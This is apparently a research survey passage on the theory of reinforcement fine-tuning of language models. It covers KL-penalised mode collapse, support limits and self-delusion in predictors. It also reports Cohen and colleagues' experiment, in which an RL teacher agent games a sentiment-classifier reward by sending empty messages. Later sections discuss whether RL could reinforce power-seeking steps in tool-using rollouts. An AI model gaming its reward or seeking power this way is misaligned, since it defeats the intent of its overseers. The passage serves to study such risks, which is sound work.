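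A small calculation shows how that path can favour one answer. Suppose two right answers start with probabilities 0.20 and 0.10 and a wrong one with 0.70, and the model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each. The gradient of the average reward, R, changes the logit of an answer with probability π and reward r at the rate π(r − R). If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the gap between the right answers' logits grows at the rate (π₁ − π₂)(1 − R), which is positive as long as the first is more likely and the model still makes mistakes. When the model is right 93 per cent of the time, the two right answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.13, and at 98 per cent they have 0.90 and 0.08. Conditioning the starting distribution on a right answer would instead give 0.67 and 0.33. The calculation uses exact gradients, so sampling error does not contribute to this difference.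 A real network shares its weights among all answers, which could make the effect stronger or weaker.

Actual training also introduces sampling error. A rare correct answer is missing from most groups of rollouts, and in those groups every update that favours another correct answer tends to lower the rare one's probability. Over many steps the increases and decreases could average out, but once the answer is so rare that it is no longer sampled, the increases stop.

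The conditioning view also relies on the reward being a function of the text alone. When a model uses tools, the outcome depends partly on luck, and conditioning on success is no longer equivalent to optimising the KL-penalised objective. Suppose one command succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the base model uses each equally often, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Conditioning on success gives the first command a probability of 60 per cent, because it accounts for that share of the successful attempts. The KL-penalised objective multiplies each command's probability by the exponential of its *average* reward divided by β, then normalises, so with β at 0.05 it gives the first command 98 per cent.

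Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why, in one large set of RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also take the reward model as given.

### Why common settings favour a single answer

Even a run that does reach the penalised optimum may end up with little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs at the optimum:

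ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

With β at 0.001, a common value and the one DeepSeek used, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the base model. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so nearly all the probability goes to whichever scores highest. With pass-or-fail rewards, all correct answers get the same score, so they keep the base model's proportions. A valid solution that was 15 times less likely than the usual one under the base model remains 15 times less likely at any value of β.

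Raising β doesn't always increase variety either. In one of their examples, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the first is 6.7 times as likely as the second under the base model. The optimal policy gives them equal probability at β = 0.132, favors the higher-reward output at lower values of β, and favors the output that was more likely under the base model at higher values.

This helps resolve an apparent contradiction with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto a few outputs. The proof shows that every output with a positive base probability keeps a positive probability, but that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for the output to ever appear in practice.

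To test their theory, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Under the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original proportions. So unless the base model already favored 1 extremely strongly, the runs collapsed further than the optimum requires, which fits the effect of the path described above better than it fits their theory.

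Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward for rarer outputs among those that score above a threshold. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer an output is than the most common of these outputs, which makes them all equally likely at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward objective and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, so that at the optimum an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

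### Can training reach what the base model never writes?

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that RLVR cannot give positive probability to a right answer if the base model gives it zero probability, because training learns from samples and that answer is never sampled. The set of right answers with positive probability, called the support, can therefore only stay the same or shrink, so with unlimited attempts the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

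The theorem has little bearing on real language models, as the paper acknowledges. The last layer of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so every token has a positive probability at every step. Every string, including every correct proof short enough to fit in the output, therefore has a positive probability and is already in the base model's support. With unlimited attempts, the base model would solve every problem that has a solution, but so would a program that picked tokens at random. Exact zeros arise only when developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling.

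For this reason, Wu and colleagues also define an empirical support, the set of right answers whose probability is above a small cut-off, such as one in 10,000. They prove that an update can give an output below the cut-off only a limited probability. Without deliberate exploration, the limit in this section's notation is e^(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ)), where τ is a threshold for the tail and δ is how far the model has already moved from the base in KL divergence. This limit is informative only when the penalty is strong and the model has moved little. With β at 0.5, it falls below 1 only if δ is less than about 0.009 nats, and with β at 0.001 the first factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰. The limit therefore doesn't show that training at common settings keeps the model close to the base.

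The penalised optimum can make rare correct answers likely enough to find by sampling. A revised version of the paper shows that the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor (4.5 in the worked example at β = 0.5), so pass@k cannot fall for any k. If trained models do worse than their base models when given many attempts, the cause must be a departure from this optimum, such as finite sampling or interference between problems that share the same weights.

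The first version also stated that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the outputs, which the worked example contradicts. Entropy there rises from 0.90 nats in the base model to 1.04 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.26 at β = 0.2. It rises at first because taking probability from a favoured wrong answer makes the distribution more even. The revised version makes the same correction with a two-answer example, in which the right answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and entropy roughly doubles.

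In practice, the difficulty of finding good answers limits training. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a base model covers good answers by the largest ratio π\*(y)/π₀(y), which they call the coverage coefficient. This is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model to get a good answer by chance. In the worked example, it is 4.5 at β = 0.5 and 9.4 at β = 0.2.

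They prove that in the worst case, any algorithm must either check the reward of a fixed fraction of all possible outputs, which is hopelessly many, or draw a number of samples that grows with the smallest of three quantities: the coverage coefficient, e^(1/(2β)), and e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features that describe an output. The proof uses a case with a single good output that the base model rarely produces. An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until that output appears, or it can search the possible settings of the policy for one that makes the output likely, which takes time exponential in d.

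Standard methods check the reward of nearly every output they sample, so poor coverage increases the number of reward checks as well as the number of samples. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many outputs but checks the reward only when an output's features differ enough from those of outputs already scored. The number of reward checks therefore does not depend on coverage, although the number of samples still does. This could save a lot of time when people provide the scores, and less when a program can check a sum in milliseconds.

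Exploring step by step can take far fewer attempts than sampling whole outputs. Suppose a solution consists of 20 steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time. A complete solution turns up about once in a million samples, but each step alone takes only about two attempts on average. Under a further assumption about how the best policy can be represented, Foster and colleagues show that the number of attempts an algorithm needs can depend on the base model's coverage of individual tokens rather than whole outputs. All these results are for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Training a full network also changes its features, and learning from easier problems may make a hard solution more likely before the model has ever sampled it.

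Tajwar and colleagues compared prediction with reinforcement learning when coverage is poor. They trained a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet from scratch, using either log loss or a reward of 1 for naming the right class. With log loss, which uses the right class for each image, the network improved steadily. With an ordinary policy gradient, it made no meaningful progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image, because it started with a low chance of guessing right. Their method, which averages over successful guesses only, came close to log loss when it had enough guesses. A large part of the gap therefore came from how ordinary reinforcement learning weights rare successes, rather than from the lack of information in a pass-or-fail signal.

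### How a reward-seeker can exploit an imitator's uncertainty

A model can also move too far from its base, earning reward by doing things that people would not do. Developers also use the KL penalty to prevent this, but *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty is unreliable for this purpose when the base model predicts human behaviour.

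Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator trained on that person gives it a probability of 0.01. The imitation is good by the usual measure, since the KL divergence from person to imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from policy to person is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never would. Pretraining keeps the divergence from person to imitator small, and the KL penalty keeps the divergence from policy to imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence from policy to person.

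The main theorem shows that a clever policy can make far more of the imitator's uncertainty than this. The imitator, ξ, is an ideal Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all the computable ways in which a demonstrator might behave, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Let U be the reward-seeker's utility function, h the history so far, and E an event that happens now for the first time. Then for any value v below the best attainable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

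KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / ln 2

where d is a small constant, the same for every E and U, and for any length of time. In words, as soon as something simple happens for the first time, a nearly reward-maximising policy is available at a modest total cost in KL divergence, even if the demonstrator would never have behaved that way.

Like the construction of the dogmatic prior, the proof relies on hypotheses that agree about everything so far. For each program that could describe the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until E occurs and then pursues U. This second program needs some number of extra bits, Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. Because E has never happened before, the two have made the same predictions, and past data has not changed their relative weight. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ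 that the demonstrator is about to start pursuing U. If the reward-seeker then pursues U, it diverges from the imitator by at most Δ ln 2 nats, which is within the bound. If Δ is 20, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats in total, however long the policy then runs.

More training data helps very little. The simplest novel events stop being novel, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other constraints can be worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

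The theorem shows that such policies exist and incur only a small penalty, but not that gradient descent will find one. The claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous is based on other work about imperfect reward functions.

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, an open-weight language model without reinforcement fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not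 exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They analysed three runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10, after discarding a fourth that learned poorly.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also changed the line spacing to fit more of these exchanges, and so more rewards, into the episode. It used most of the budget on the first few messages, because once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral itself predicted more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. A per-token limit can be misleading, because when the episodes were longer and the total budget was the same, empty messages were as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

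GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the base model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82 per cent. It also judged the 20-nat agent simpler and more predictable than the base model 96 per cent of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, and conclude that the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. That is a guess about the training data, which they did not examine. The web contains many broken transcripts, so a language model may be right to assign some probability to a run of blank lines.

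By the paper's own account, the experiment confirms that an agent can switch an imitative model to a simple behaviour with only a small divergence penalty and then keep it there. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned any reward. The theorem is also about an ideal predictor that no one can build. Still, the divergence budgets in the experiment were tight by current standards. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a divergence of 20 nats subtracts only 0.02 from the objective, so a strategy that gained even a few hundredths of a point of reward would still raise the objective.

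### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses that are still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. It asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

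If the threshold for plausibility is low enough, the true demonstrator very probably stays in the set of plausible models forever. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take becomes impossible. Requests for help also become rarer, because the cube of their probability has a finite sum over all time, which rules out a constant rate such as one in ten.

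No one knew how to compute such an imitator for a large model when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a failure could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from all the models. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

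Some evidence from robotics suggests that real networks may lack the open-mindedness that the theorem depends on. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where an ideal Bayesian would have been unsure, the networks assigned nearly all their probability to a single action, often a poor one. The KL penalty then grew enormously whenever the learning agent tried anything else, which made training slow and unstable. An imitator based on Gaussian processes, whose predictions become less certain away from their data, avoided the problem, and the agent learned much better.

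Those networks predicted continuous movements from a few demonstrations, so the result may not apply to a language model trained on trillions of tokens. Mixtral did leave enough probability on silence for an agent to exploit. But the two failures need opposite corrections, because an overconfident imitator blocks useful new behaviour, while one that leaves too much probability on unfamiliar actions allows behaviour that no demonstrator would show. Li and Teng's result on rare openings suggests that developers can't tell from a low average loss which failure their model has in an unfamiliar situation.

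## When a predictor's own outputs become its evidence

The imitators in the previous section went wrong because they predicted people imperfectly, but even a perfect predictor can go wrong once it starts to act, because it may treat its own actions as if a better-informed person had chosen them. Pretraining produces this failure, and further training on the model's own outputs can fix it.

### Observing an action and performing it

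Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with an example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

In these records, the opened box always contains the prize, so the model correctly learns to expect a prize after seeing the expert open a box. By Bayes' rule, if the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is

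(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

because the expert would certainly open box 1 if it held the prize and would never open it otherwise.

When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability one half. This is the right forecast of what the expert would do. The words "opens box 1" then become part of the model's context, where they look just like the expert's record, so the model predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

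Picking a box at random gives no evidence about where the prize is. Statisticians write do(a) for an action that is set from outside rather than merely observed. To calculate with do(a), one leaves out the factor for how likely the expert was to take the action and keeps the factor for what happened afterwards. The probability of a prize given do(open box 1) is then one half. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

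The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. One pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm starts with a probability of 0.20 for each. If it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the loss alone should lower the probability that arm 3 is best to 0.08. But the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best one, so if the imitator also counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33. Counted this way, each losing pull doubles the odds that the arm is best, so the imitator can become more and more confident in an arm that keeps losing.

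Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for an imitator of this kind. In two of them, the imitator settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those it pulled the same arm 19 times and won only five times. In three more runs, the imitator did not treat its own choices as evidence and learned only from the payouts, and it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run. This corrected rule is a form of Thompson sampling, the exploration method described earlier.

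In ordinary text, the hidden information is whatever the writer knew or intended but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the context, the model is likely to continue as though Maxwell were the author. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small if the rest of the context makes the hidden information clear, and can be large if the context is ambiguous.

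More text of the same kind doesn't help, because even a perfect predictor of the expert's records makes this mistake. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having the expert say at each step what they would have done. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, while its own action stays in the context. Over many tasks, the model learns that its own actions don't predict the expert's. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

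### Retraining on the model's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert, using a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed at random. A small transformer learned from games played by experts who knew the whole code, so in its training data the lock always opened once the expert had finished. The researchers then had the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures and trained it further on those records.

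The delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, measured as the KL divergence between the model's forecast of whether the lock had opened and the true frequency. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because retraining did not reveal the five random switches. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05 per cent of games.

This retraining was still training by prediction, on records of the model's own actions and their true outcomes. The repair therefore came from on-policy data and needed no reward. Reinforcement fine-tuning is less direct, because it changes the probabilities of what the model writes and doesn't necessarily train its predictions of the outcomes. It corrects a delusion only if the delusion lowers the reward. The delusion would lower the reward on the slot machine, where 20 pulls of a wrong arm win five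 times on average and 20 pulls of the best arm win 15 times.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error that concerns the model's own future behaviour. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. When players choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. Suppose a model trains on these games and then has to continue a game labelled as a win. It starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, as though a random player were going to finish the game. If it started with a diamond, however, it would go on to play two more and win.

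If the model retrains on its own winning games, the probability of a first diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, with the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if every action starts with some positive probability. They tried it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. When the model moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83. Their measure of the mismatch between the model's play when aiming to win and its ordinary predictions did not fall steadily, but the theory implies only that it will vanish in the limit.

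### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

An imitator can fail even if it sees everything the expert sees. One mistake may take it into a situation the expert never entered, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another.

Suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, earns a point for each correct step, and earns nothing after its first mistake. It loses about 5 points on average in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and more points left to lose after it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell with showing in 2010 that the loss can in fact grow with the square of the episode length.

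Ross and colleagues' 2011 DAgger algorithm corrects the imitator on-policy. The imitator acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and the imitator trains on those answers. The bound on its loss is then proportional to μH, where H is the number of steps and μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If every mistake in the example lost only one point, the expected losses would be 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. On-policy correction teaches an imitator how to recover from mistakes, but only where recovery is possible. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again.

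Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for many imitators trained by log loss. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the expert's policy is one of N candidates. With n demonstrations and a maximum total reward of R per episode, the imitator's shortfall is at most of order

R ln N / n

The bound depends on the number of steps, H, only through R. If each step can earn up to one point, then R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable.

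The improvement depends on using one policy for all steps. A policy that is wrong once in a thousand steps is much more likely to err in a 1,000-step demonstration than in a 10-step one, so longer demonstrations also provide more evidence against it. Log loss uses this evidence because it adds up over the whole demonstration. If the imitator learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so in this respect it resembles an imitator with a single policy.

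Human text fits the other assumptions less well. People continue the same text in different ways. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert acts at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition similar to recoverability makes it linear. Their theorem also assumes that the expert's choice depends only on what the imitator can see, so it doesn't cover the prize in the box. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. The results for language generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still expect on-policy correction to help in practice, and consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

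Language models also make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

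The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Larger models handled long histories better, but not faulty ones. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. This resembles self-delusion, with the writer's competence as the hidden information. A text with many wrong sums probably comes from someone who is bad at sums, so a good predictor gives a higher probability to further wrong sums.

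Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and were trained with reinforcement learning, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern and more inclined to get the answer right. But these models also worked out each turn afresh, and the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors on models that don't reason first, too. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

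Reinforcement fine-tuning resembles DAgger because it trains the model on situations its own outputs lead to. If the model makes a mistake in a rollout, notices it and still reaches the right answer, training makes both the correction and the answer more likely. But a reward on sampled rollouts can't teach a recovery that the model has never tried, whereas DAgger can, because it supplies the expert's action at every step. A reward also doesn't supply facts that the model can't see, such as the five random switches in the padlock.

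### Consequence-blindness

Training on whole rollouts also changes what each token gets credit for. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the two stages change the weights in these directions:

pretraining: Σ ∇ ln π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), with x taken from existing text

reinforcement: A(x) Σ ∇ ln π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), with x written by the model

Here xₜ is the token at position t, the sum runs over all positions, and ∇ ln π is the change in the weights that most increases the token's log-probability. The advantage A(x) depends on how the whole rollout turned out. An early token therefore gets credit or blame for everything after it, whereas in pretraining the later text is the same whatever the model predicts.

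Suppose a passage continues with word A half the time and word B the other half. After A the next word is always the same, and after B it is one of four equally likely words. If a model predicting this text raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, its average loss on the first word rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Its average loss on the second word stays at 0.69, because B still appears in half the passages. If the model instead wrote both words itself and its reward were the log-probability it gave to the second, always writing A would raise the average reward from −0.69 to 0.

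The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining on human text "consequence-blind" for this reason. It argues that such training gives a model no reason to gather resources or avoid being shut down as a means to better predictions, because no such action could have lowered its loss.

A consequence-blind model can still look ahead. Working out how the opponent would reply helps it predict the next move in a chess game. Pretraining also rewards preparation for later tokens, because the internal calculations at one position feed into predictions at later ones, and training adjusts the calculations to improve those predictions. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", for example, it retrieves facts about the tower before any question about it arrives. Training can change these calculations to help predict later words, but the words in the training text stay fixed.

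The argument weakens when the training text includes the output of language models, because a model's predictions can then influence what it or its successors learn from. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own text will only confirm its delusions. If people mostly publish the outputs they like, their selection also works much like a reward.

The main objection is that a predictor can imitate people who pursue goals. A good base model asked to continue the diary of an ambitious politician will write plans for gaining power. The essay accepts this and says that consequence-blindness does not in itself restrict what a model does. It replies that such plans serve the character, not the predictor. This distinction matters for how the model behaves across prompts, since a different character would have different goals, but it offers little reassurance if someone has connected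 the model to tools that carry out the politician's plans.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation limits the worst outcomes. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. They also argue that no part of an advanced predictor would have reason to try to control the world in order to predict it better. Before any such attempt, the part's choices would have affected only calculations inside the computer, and the simplest account of its experience would be that they affect nothing else. These arguments concern human extinction and good imitators of people, so they don't rule out smaller harms or cover a model that training on reward has moved away from imitation.

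How far reinforcement fine-tuning removes consequence-blindness depends partly on what a rollout includes. In a single mathematics answer, a token can get credit only for its effect on the rest of that answer. In a long task with tools, an early command that changed a file or obtained access to a server can also get credit if it helped to raise the final score. This kind of training can therefore reinforce a step towards seeking power whenever that step helps to raise the score within the same rollout, though whether trained models come to seek power is a question for experiments.

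## How much reinforcement adds: information, weights and internal mechanisms

How much reinforcement fine-tuning can change a pretrained model depends partly on how much the model can learn from its rewards. Researchers have tried to measure this in bits of information, changes to the weights and changes to the model's internal workings. Their answers vary enormously, mainly because a very small change to a model can have a large effect on its behavior.

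### Bits per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it equals 0.69 nats. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.1 and only 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. A rare success is very informative (6.6 bits at p = 0.01), but nearly all the rollouts on such a problem are failures, which the model's record already made likely.

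The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn from reinforcement and from pretraining. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows only how common each token is can learn about 11 bits from the next one. Late in pretraining, when the model can guess much of the text from context, this falls to about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail mark, which carries at most one bit, so it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode could run to a million tokens. He concludes that moving to reinforcement reduces the information available per hour of training by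 a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 5.3 million rollouts. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, so the model could have received at most 5.3 million bits from these marks, or about 0.7 megabytes. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens at 3 bits each, or nearly 4 terabytes.

Ord calls these figures ceilings, since a model may learn less than the signal offers. A reward that gives partial credit, however, could carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little, while success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will limit the breadth of models' abilities more than their depth. Reinforcement would then make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that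 appeared when developers scaled up pretraining.

### Credit for a success

Another way to divide the credit is by how much each stage raises the chance of success. Suppose a random string of tokens solves a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the base model solves it once in 1,000 attempts, and the model after reinforcement solves it nine times in ten. Pretraining has multiplied the probability by 10⁹⁷, which is about 322 doublings, or bits of selection. Reinforcement has multiplied it by 900, which is about 10 bits. The numbers are made up, but the imbalance doesn't depend much on them, because almost no random strings are even readable text.

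The last 10 bits make the model useful in practice. Small improvements can also add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, it completes the task once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training that raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent lets the model complete the whole task 36 per cent of the time. The task gains 65 bits, although each step gains less than 3.3.

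The usual explanation for why such a thin signal works so well is that a reward provides few bits but all of them concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise. When a model samples several solutions to a problem, many of their features, such as a turn of phrase, have no bearing on success. These features appear about as often in right solutions as in wrong ones, so their effects cancel over repeated sampling, while the effects of useful features accumulate. A model trained on a demonstration, by contrast, must learn the wording along with the method, because nothing in the demonstration indicates which of the two matters.

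On this account, reinforcement works well only when the model needs a small correction. No existing reinforcement run would provide enough pass-or-fail grades to teach a model a language from scratch.

A small amount of information can still have a large effect on what a model tries to do. A chess program that plays to win and one that plays to lose may differ by a single minus sign. If pretraining has taught a model to write as thousands of different characters, a few bits might be enough to determine which one it usually writes as. The number of bits reinforcement provides therefore limits how many facts it can teach, but doesn't usefully limit how far it can change a model's goals or dispositions. Those goals need not come from reinforcement, though, since a base model can already imitate people who pursue goals.

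### The share of compute

Leading developers seldom publish how they split computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outside guesses for reinforcement learning range from about a fifth of training compute to more than half. Even an exact figure would not show how much each stage contributed to the model's abilities. A sensible developer will move compute between the stages until one more unit would bring the same benefit in either. Because pretraining has diminishing returns, a large share for reinforcement learning suggests that one more unit of compute there is as useful as one more unit of pretraining, not that the two stages have contributed equally overall.

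Pretraining also remains a source of new abilities. In a study at OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### Changes to the weights

If reinforcement learning adds little information, a small change to the network should be enough to store it. Morris and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a Qwen model of about 7 billion parameters. They froze the original weights and trained only a handful of new numbers, which fixed random matrices converted into changes to the weights. With 13 such numbers, GRPO raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning on worked answers reached only 83. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems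 in each of three passes.

Some of that gain may have come from something other than better reasoning. In a second set of results in the same paper, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before any training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers, so the prompt or the answer format probably mattered a lot in the first test. Qwen models also needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, possibly because their pretraining data included similar problems. Harder problems required more trained numbers. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics started at 13 per cent on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, and reached 20 per cent with 196 trained numbers, 30 per cent with about 100,000 and 40 per cent with all 7.6 billion.

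*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a small add-on to a base model learned, from just 100 problems, to copy the probabilities of a model that had already been through reinforcement. The add-on had less than half a per cent as many parameters as the base model. In all four pairs of models, the base model with the add-on matched the reinforced model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

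These experiments show that a small change is enough, but not whether ordinary training, which can adjust every weight, makes a small change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. For R1-Zero the figure was 86 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. The weights that reinforcement changed lay in nearly every matrix of the network, and the changes were almost "full rank", meaning that they could not be reduced to a few directions, as the changes made by a small add-on can.

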